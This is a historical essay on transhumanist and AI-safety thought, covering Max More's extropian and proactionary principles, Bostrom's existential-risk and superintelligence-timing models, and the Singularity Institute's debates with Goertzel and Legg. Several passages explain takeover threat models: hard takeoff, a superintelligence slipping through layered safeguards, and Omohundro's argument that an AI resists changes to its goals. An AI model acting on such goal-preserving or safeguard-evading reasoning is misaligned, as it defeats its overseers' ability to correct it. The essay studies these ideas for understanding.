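Max More recommended Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, among other books, to anyone who wanted to understand the extropians. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) set out five ideas that extropians shared to varying degrees: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. For More, boundless expansion meant seeking ever more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, removing political and biological limits, and eventually settling the universe.

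Spontaneous order is a pattern that arises unplanned from many people's separate choices, as prices do in a market. More argued that no group of experts could understand an economy well enough to run it, because prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He rejected coercion even for the supposed "good of the whole", and expected society to move beyond democracy to a system in which many independent agents share power.

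More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he expected caution to come from owners and from people who would live long enough to suffer from their own mistakes. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that extropians worried about the environment for their own sake rather than their grandchildren's, and that private ownership of resources, even the air, might help. Owners of the air could sue polluters, but this remedy depends on someone surviving to sue, so it would not work for extinction. More also accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe. An extropian who became convinced that a new technology might kill everyone would sound much like the people he was attacking.

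In the next version of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) renamed boundless expansion "perpetual progress" and replaced spontaneous order with headings such as "open society". He now wrote that extropians were not attached to any particular economic structure. One reader, in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, complained in capital letters that a favourite principle had gone. But the beliefs changed less than the headings, as More kept the line about expanding into the universe without end and still opposed coercive control by "self-proclaimed experts".

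### A more academic transhumanism

In February 1998, Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association with the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" (Bostrom 1998, *Announcement*). The association would promote research into the science and philosophy of the future and encourage reasoned debate.

Transhumanists also disagreed about politics. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* describes a libertarian wing that stresses each person's right to upgrade themselves, and a progressive wing, represented above all by James Hughes, that wants the benefits to reach humanity at large. Bostrom's announcement came three years before the first version of his paper on existential risk, so the new organisation probably did not arise from a quarrel about extinction.

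*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grew partly out of the nanotechnology debate. Bostrom presented an early version at a Foresight gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Robert Freitas and Mike Treder for their comments and Bill Joy for discussions. He classified risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Having a car stolen is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so even a terrible world war would not be an existential disaster if humanity recovered.

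Under this definition, whether something is an existential risk also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because there was some reason for doubt when it took place.

He divided existential disasters into four classes:

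| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone deliberately releases destructive nanomachines |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it contains very little of what would have been desirable | One mind copied onto a computer takes power and shuts everyone else out |
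| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends time on anything unproductive |

Bostrom ranked "bangs", his term for sudden extinction disasters, roughly by likelihood. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it.

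An extropian could welcome the concept of a crunch, but Bostrom accepted a use of force that More's principles ruled out. He imagined that one laboratory had built an assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and that no defence yet existed. If a country then refused to join an international regulatory system and could not be persuaded, he thought other states would have a duty to compel it, with a pre-emptive attack if necessary. He also saw danger in central power, and included a lasting repressive world government in his list of disasters.

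### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom doubted that governments could ban any technology that promised large profits. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with machines that copied themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. He saw more hope in influencing which inventions came first, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. Foresight had already proposed building defences against replicators first, and Bostrom turned this into a general strategy. In biology, it would mean developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying new biological weapons.

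Bostrom applied the same reasoning to AI. A superintelligence could help people design defences against nanomachines, but nanomachines would do little to make a superintelligence safe. He therefore wanted superintelligence early, even though he listed it among the things that could kill everyone. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point.

The strategy works only if people can tell protective research from dangerous research, which can be hard. In one of Bostrom's own examples, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Few people would have thought to delay research on mouse contraceptives. Slowing a dangerous technology also requires some of the same enforcement as a ban, although a partial delay can still help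 if defenders use the time well.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

If advanced technology would allow many more people to live good lives, delaying it means that some of those lives are never lived. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contained about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each of them lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Counting people simulated on computers would raise the figure to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

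These numbers look like an overwhelming argument for speed. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion because people might also fail to settle space at all. One way to set out the calculation is to suppose that a future civilisation would produce the same amount of good every year until a fixed end date *T* years from now, and that *P* is the chance that humanity survives to create it. The expected good is then proportional to *P* × *T*. If people wait *d* years and use the time to cut existential risk by one percentage point, the chance of success rises to *P* + 0.01, but the time available falls to *T* − *d*. Waiting breaks even when:

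(*P* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *P* × *T*, which gives *d* = 0.01*T* / (*P* + 0.01)

If *T* is a billion years, the top of the fraction is ten million years. The bottom is a probability, which cannot be more than one, so the break-even delay is at least ten million years. If humanity's chance of survival is 50 per cent, the break-even delay is nearly twenty million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could delay space settlement by more than decades, so in this calculation even a tiny improvement in safety is worth the delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should make reducing existential risk their first four priorities.

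The calculation needs several ethical premises:

- Creating a new happy person is good, so a life that never begins is a real loss.
- Each person's welfare counts in full, however many other happy people there are.
- Lives in the distant future count about as much as lives now. Bostrom thought that his broader argument could survive some discounting, but an ordinary rate would transform this result. If people valued the future 1 per cent less for each year they had to wait, one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of only one or two years, if the chance of survival was at least 50 per cent.
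- People should choose whatever produces the most good on average, even if most of that good depends on a small change in probability.

The ten-million-year figure also assumes that waiting creates no new danger, so it accounts only for lost time. If nuclear war and other threats carried a 0.1 per cent chance of existential disaster each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, cancelling the reduction gained from the extra safety work. Anyone deciding on a real delay would have to compare the risk it removes with the risk it adds, and Bostrom had argued a year earlier that a superintelligence could reduce many of the other risks.

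### The deaths that nobody counts

Max More worried about a much more immediate harm. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held the Vital Progress Summit, with contributions from Kurzweil, Freitas and Christine Peterson, to oppose the precautionary principle, which already appeared in many environmental treaties. A well-known version from 1999 called for precautions against possible harm even before scientists had established cause and effect, and it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead.

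After the summit, More's *The Proactionary Principle* proposed shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted restrictions. It said they should rely on science instead of popular fears, treat natural dangers as seriously as man-made ones, count the benefits people would lose, and keep limits in proportion to the danger.

The best argument for More's principle is that people also die when technologies are blocked, and hardly anyone notices. Suppose a new heart drug would save 10,000 people a year and a regulator spends two extra years checking it. Twenty thousand people who could have lived will die, but their relatives will blame heart disease. If the regulator approves the drug quickly and it kills 200 people, newspapers will print their names and officials will lose their jobs. The regulator therefore has a strong reason to be too slow. Econlib (2007) described this as opportunity cost,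 which is what people give up by choosing one thing over another. On the life-extension site Fight Aging!, a post about More's draft warned that relinquishment would lead to "millions of avoidable deaths" from disease and ageing.

Max More argued that a rule banning any technology until its makers prove it harmless would have prevented electricity, X-rays and chlorinated drinking water. This is a strong objection to such a rule, but a weaker one to the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and requires cost-effective measures. More quoted that version too, but rejected all versions of the principle.

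Max More's proactionary principle is harder to apply to extinction. He wanted people to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, but also to give priority to irreversible harm. Extinction caused by a machine that nobody has built is both hypothetical and irreversible, so these criteria conflict. He also preferred repairing damage and compensating victims to prohibiting things, but neither repair nor compensation is possible after extinction. He told decision-makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value, and someone who followed that advice and counted future lives as Bostrom did could support very strict limits.

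### Giving priority to people now alive

Bostrom had already explained in 2003 why some people should care more about speed. On a person-affecting view, an action is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist regardless of that action. Extinction would still be terrible, because everyone alive would lose an average of perhaps forty years, but the trillions of people who would never be born would not count, since never being born harms nobody. If new technology could let people now alive live for a very long time, they would lose enormously by dying just before it arrived, so they would have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

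More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied this view to AI in detail. He rejected the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He compared humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die without it.

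His first model offers only two choices, to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of about forty years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

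(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 per cent

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed medical benefit. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The same model shows how much the ethical premise matters. Suppose a launch has an 80 per cent chance of success. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 1 per cent of 1,400 years, or fourteen years, to average life expectancy. Waiting a year subtracts about twenty-seven years, because 2.5 per cent of people die and each loses an expected 1,120 years, while the survivors gain a year of ordinary life. One percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of about six months, compared with more than ten million years in the calculation from *Astronomical Waste*.

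People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's second model, the danger shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, and the best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would save no more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. The best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk if people launch today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ (1/1,400 a year). If the number in square brackets is one or less, the model favours launching at once. Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

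| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | Risk shrinks by 10% a year | Risk shrinks by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2½ years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4½ years |

Very slow progress often favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves so little, while very fast progress makes a short wait sufficient. Even the best launch time in the model can carry a high risk. In the middle column, it comes when there is still a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

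After adding more realistic details, Bostrom concluded that people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait longer. People who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. Effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify a delay of decades, although Bostrom did not estimate how likely such treatment was.

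Bostrom suggested that safety research would go fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superhuman work, because they could then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He called this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on developers stopping when they are closest to a huge prize and their competitors are close behind. Bostrom recognised this problem and noted that the leading companies were then only a few months apart. He also warned that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

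Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the paper a "striking evolution in his thinking". The mathematician Olle Haggstrom placed it on the side of AI accelerationism, which he found "abhorrent" in the circumstances. The label is partly fair, because when Bostrom let his imaginary decision-maker control the pace of research as well as the final pause, many scenarios favoured launching earlier than would otherwise happen. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing even with a non-zero chance of extinction, which understates the paper's threshold of 97 per cent.

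Bostrom had already made this argument in 2002, when he wrote that if a good future must include the people now alive, even a safe transition that came eighty years later would be an existential disaster. He left open whether to accept the premise. In 2026 he turned to exploring this premise at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without saying that it was right. His online introduction to the paper explained that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but had left this out to keep the paper from growing. The paper is good evidence about what follows from a concern for the living, but it does not refute the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste*.

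### The extropians argue again

On 9 January 2026 four veterans of the extropians' mailing list met online for a discussion organised by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. They were More; Natasha Vita-More, who had chaired the 2004 summit; Anders Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford; and Yudkowsky, who had promoted superintelligence on the list before he changed his mind. Mindplex's account of the event, *An extropian festival* (2026), is by a writer who openly sides with the supporters of AI.

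Max More argued that not using general AI was also a risk, because everyone now alive would die of ageing. Yudkowsky replied that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die sooner. Both could accept Bostrom's first model and still disagree, because even that model rules out a launch if the risk of extinction is above 97 per cent. Much of their dispute is therefore over two factual questions, how dangerous the machines would be and whether more research could make them safe.

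Yudkowsky was pessimistic mainly because nobody can inspect a large language model well enough to know why it does what it does. Other participants expected engineers to use these models to build a different kind of AI whose reasoning people could follow. That would answer his objection only if the transparent system arrived before a dangerous opaque one.

They also disagreed about whether imperfect safety measures could be enough. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several layers of protection cover one another's holes. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But a superintelligence might look for a route through every layer at once, and the safeguards would not then fail independently. Vita-More pointed out that the four of them had known each other for decades and were not "aligned"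 either. People with different aims often live together peacefully, but none of them is powerful enough to get rid of all the others.

The old extropian distrust of central control came up again in the debate over how to stop a reckless government. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, and he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. This is close to what Bostrom proposed in 2002 for countries that refused to regulate assemblers. The alternative in the discussion was a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, much like the shields Drexler described in 1986. It would need no world authority to decide who may build what, but it would have to work before the first dangerous superintelligence appeared.

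## The Singularity Institute and the builders of general AI, 2000–2014

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. By the singularity he meant the point at which minds smarter than people would take over research and make the future impossible to predict. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, quotes the essay's opening calculation. Computers were doubling in speed every two years. Once AIs did the research, each doubling would still take two years of work, but a machine running twice as fast would do that work in one year, and the next machine in six months. The total wait would be:

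2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By Yudkowsky's calculation, progress would become almost infinitely fast four years after the first human-level AI. His figures pointed to 2021, and he wrote that he would like to bring it about sooner. The calculation holds only if research consists entirely of thinking. Engineers also have to build factories and wait for experiments to finish, and faster thinking does not speed up either.

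### A plan for superintelligence by 2010

In *SITE*, a message to the extropians' mailing list on 1 January, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a long document called "The Plan to Singularity". He wanted volunteers to develop AI in the open and so start a new industry, with 2010 as the target date. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a 2008 essay reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, he described his strategy of those years as getting any superintelligence at all, as fast as possible, preferably by trying every method at once. He was in a hurry partly because he feared that someone would build weapons with nanotechnology first.

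Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that the institute had made much of the document obsolete. A private team would now design a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, with no plan to develop it in the open.

### Why he thought it would be safe

Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would discover true morality and follow it. He reconstructed his 1997 argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, all outcomes are equally good and building a superintelligence can do no harm. If it has one, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, and a superintelligence might succeed. With *p* as the chance that life has a meaning, the value of building the machine is:

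*p* × (value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second part is always zero, so only the first part matters. Yudkowsky also assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. On this view, anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was implying either that extinction was right or that nothing was right or wrong.

The argument leaves out the possibility that the machine wipes out humanity even though doing so is wrong. A machine could know exactly what people mean by "right" and have no motive to act on it. In that case the first part of the sum could be an enormous loss.

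Yudkowsky began to doubt the belief around 2000, but for some time this made little difference to his plans. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute published in June 2001, described design features meant to make an AI benevolent and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's. By his later account, he saw this work as insurance for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. He still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and in July 2001 it began developing its own programming language, Flare. When he considered whether anyone should slow down, he repeated the usual arguments against relinquishment, which Joy's critics had used a year earlier.

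### Intelligence without morality

Yudkowsky gave up his old belief in late 2002, while writing a science-fiction story involving a physical effect that made a chosen outcome happen without any thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls comparing this effect with natural selection and human intelligence and concluding that all three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

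An intelligent machine of this kind takes in information and uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of each possible action. It scores those outcomes with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and takes the action with the highest expected score. A better model helps the machine get higher scores, but it doesn't improve the rule. Bostrom later named this idea, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing, by turning all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

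The new view shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. It does not settle how hard it would be for engineers to give an AI such goals, and Yudkowsky and the builders of general AI came to disagree about this.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he then decided to stop and say "I'm not ready". He found this hard because people in the field respected programmers with code, or at least with a plan to write some. He had also grown up believing the future was indestructible. Even after accepting that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he had assumed the singularity could not go wrong.

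These essays are memoirs, written about six years after the events. Yudkowsky admits that he was unsure of the order of events, or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. Some dated records support him. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-edited history, the institute cancelled Flare in 2003. In April of that year Yudkowsky told supporters that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract exceptional programmers. But the purposes that the institute gave on its tax forms changed much more slowly:

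| Years | Main purpose on the tax form |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying general AI, and build a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and make humanity more likely to survive future technologies |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

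Human survival first appears in 2010, and even in 2013 the institute kept open the option of building a superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 was therefore about when and how to build one. For years afterwards he still hoped his own side would build it, and he and the institute campaigned only later to stop everyone from doing so.

### Legg and the problem of arriving second

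Yudkowsky's 2008 essay also addressed the usual reply to calls for caution, that a team which delays for safety will lose to one that doesn't care about it. He thought people who said this could vividly imagine losing a race but not making a mistake that killed six billion people.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand who had recently written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, objected in the comments. He thought anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He argued that the institute was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. If another group finished first, the institute's work was unlikely to matter.

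Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be a separate part added to a finished machine. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI", he wrote. He described Friendly AI research as general AI research with most possible designs ruled out as unstable. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, saw no reason to hurry a project unless its builders knew it would turn out well. Yudkowsky endorsed his reply.

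Legg was not persuaded. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. He advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was the one likely to matter.

An example with invented numbers shows what they disagreed about. Suppose a careful team could launch now with a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, or wait ten years and raise the chance to 50 per cent. Suppose too that a careless rival, whose machine has a 1 per cent chance of turning out well, is 90 per cent likely to launch during those ten years. Waiting gives humanity a chance of:

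0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

That is worse than 10 per cent, so Legg would be right to hurry. But if the careful team's present design also has only a 1 per cent chance, waiting is about six times better. Nesov accepted this kind of reasoning, saying that a plan known to have even a 1 per cent chance of success would count as a Friendly AI design, and that people should use it if disaster was otherwise nearly certain. But he thought safety was such a small target that a partly careful team would miss it completely, whereas Legg thought partial care would give a partial chance. Neither had evidence, since nobody had yet built a general AI.

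Other readers asked how much certainty Yudkowsky wanted. He replied that he did not expect to be 100 per cent sure. He wanted a precise statement of what "friendly" meant and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property when it started running, assuming the computer chips worked properly. He also wanted a theory of what would happen when the AI rewrote itself. The builders of general AI doubted that anyone could meet this standard.

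### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was trying to build general AI and had the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source general AI project. The institute was funding a project with no proof of safety in the same year that Yudkowsky wrote that such projects were foolish. After its leadership changed in 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog. Goertzel gave up his title in 2010 but remained an adviser.

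In October 2010, after the institute's supporters had filled his blog with warnings that OpenCog would kill everyone, Goertzel published an essay about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". One commenter had compared building an AI without certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. The essay also appears on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think-tank. Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from conversations and scattered writings:

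- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself so fast that people cannot stop it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything except a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

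Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the other premises. He considered human values robust because they had changed over the centuries and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He said that nobody could yet estimate how likely a takeoff was to end well or badly if the AI seemed friendly but had not been proved so.

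His objection is a good argument against the words "highly likely". If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. But a 41 per cent chance of extinction would still be an overwhelming reason for caution, and Goertzel agreed that general AI could wipe out humanity. Going ahead would be justified only if the risk were small or the losses from waiting were very large.

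He argued that not building general AI would do great harm, because many people were dying every day, other dangerous technologies were advancing anyway, and a general AI could help cure diseases and defend against attackers. He joked that people who avoided building helpful AI because of speculative fears were killing his grandmother. Six years earlier, Max More had made the same argument about blocked technologies.

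Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AI was possible. Any proof would depend on the laws of physics as currently understood and on an exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and video-game characters, and studying their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. This plan is sensible if the early systems are too weak to do lasting harm and similar enough to later ones that the findings still apply. The Scary Idea implies that one of the early systems might rapidly become far more capable before anyone had learned enough.

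Goertzel named Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson as well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. This soon looked doubtful in Bostrom's case. Goertzel himself wrote in a 2015 review that Bostrom believed superintelligence was very likely to lead to outcomes such as human extinction unless its makers met very particular conditions.

### Muehlhauser's concession

Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in November 2011 and soon began a written debate with Goertzel, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). They agreed that general AI was likely within the century, and that it might destroy humanity but could also be the best thing that ever happened.

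Goertzel complained that for years the institute's staff had answered his questions by talking about random minds, when nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like structure and goals that looked friendly, then raise it carefully and make it part of society. When he pressed the staff, he said, they fell back on the much weaker claim that the risk was above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

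Nearly twelve years after the institute's founding, Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He promised to work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he still believed. The lack of a paper gave AI researchers a fair reason to ignore the idea, though it did not make the idea false.

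They also argued over whether a very intelligent machine could keep a foolish goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and expected an intelligent system to drift away from it. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards and that the machine would have no reason to change it. He relied on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would share certain drives, including a drive to protect those goals. A machine whose goal is to make Mickey Mouse images can predict that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so it will resist the change.

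Goertzel answered that Omohundro's reasoning held only for many separate AIs competing for resources. This reply is weak because a machine with no rivals would have the same reason to protect its goal. His better point was that real minds may not run entirely on explicit goals, because consulting those goals at every step takes too much computing. If a system's behaviour comes partly from habits that no goal controls, engineers can learn much less about it from Omohundro's reasoning.

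### Research by proof

Yudkowsky spent much of 2006 to 2009 writing about human reasoning, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the discussion site he started in February 2009. Goertzel recalls that the mood at the early institute was more excited than frightened, and that supporters expected Yudkowsky to announce a solution any day. As the problem began to look harder, Yudkowsky grew more interested in whether people could think clearly enough to solve it. The institute also recruited through LessWrong.

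From November 2012 the institute ran workshops on logic, probability and how a machine could reason about itself. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. One problem from that year concerned an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Before building a better successor that follows the same rule, the AI must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb had shown that if a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can already prove the statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this about every statement, because it could then prove false statements too. The AI could establish the safety of a successor's proofs only if the successor used a weaker logic, so after many rewrites the logic would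 be very weak.

The institute's theorems were real mathematics, but in 2015 Goertzel saw no practical use for them yet. Legg's warning about working without a concrete design has held up well. From 2012 the fastest progress came from neural networks, which learn from examples and have no written-out goal or list of rules to prove things about. Yudkowsky could reply that this made them more dangerous, and that a theory's failure to fit them didn't show they were safe.

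Yudkowsky had decided in 2002 that he was not ready to write code, so the quarrels with Legg and Goertzel did not cause the institute's turn to theory. Outside criticism may have affected how the institute made that turn. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute moved from outreach to research less than a year later, though Muehlhauser had already told Goertzel that he wanted to put its arguments into proper papers.

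### The Singularity Summits

People building general AI and people worried about its risks met in person at the Singularity Summits, which the institute held every year from 2006 to 2012, starting at Stanford University. Goertzel spoke at them and praised the institute for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it. The philosopher David Chalmers turned his talk at the 2009 summit into a careful paper on whether machines would overtake people. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky and Bostrom should have written such a paper ten years earlier.

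In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis had founded to teach executives and entrepreneurs about new technology. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Timelines quotes one supporter who welcomed the sale because the summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. The new owner did not keep up the old style of meeting, so the two sides lost a regular occasion to argue face to face. They had already been disagreeing for years, so the sale was at most a result of the split.

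### The founding of DeepMind

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London to build general AI. His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in charities and on social policy. Of the three, only Legg had long been part of the discussions around the Singularity Institute. He had also worked for one of Goertzel's earlier companies and had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title.

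Hassabis and Legg spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010. There they met Peter Thiel, whose investment firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. Thiel had been donating to the Singularity Institute since at least 2006. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, also invested in DeepMind, and that winter he and another donor offered to match gifts to the institute up to $125,000. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which began five years after DeepMind, later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took general AI seriously.

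The institute's conference and donors helped DeepMind's founders start the company, but the founders already wanted to build general AI. For investors like Tallinn, funding both the institute and DeepMind could make sense. If somebody was going to build general AI, they could hope for more influence over people who had at least heard the warnings.

Legg had taken those warnings seriously. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. But DeepMind's research was very different from MIRI's. In 2013, MIRI worked on Löb's theorem. That December, DeepMind described a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and beat a human expert at three. Google bought DeepMind the next month and agreed to set up an ethics board.

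### MIRI since 2014

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, took over from Muehlhauser in 2015 and continued the mathematical programme. Its best-known result, from 2016, was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research, partly because it might help others build dangerous systems. In 2020 it announced that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed.

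MIRI then gave up on solving the problem in time. In January 2024 it said it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, and it now wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a blunter version of the Scary Idea, and the book is the kind of extended public argument for it that Goertzel had asked for, though it is not a formal proof. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls the book, in his review of the same title, by far the clearest account of beliefs that Yudkowsky had spent a quarter of a century developing. He adds that current events now provide real examples for arguments that used to be abstract. In February 2026 he invited Soares to Austin to talk about the book and take questions (Aaronson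 2026).

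## OpenAI, Anthropic and the people who left

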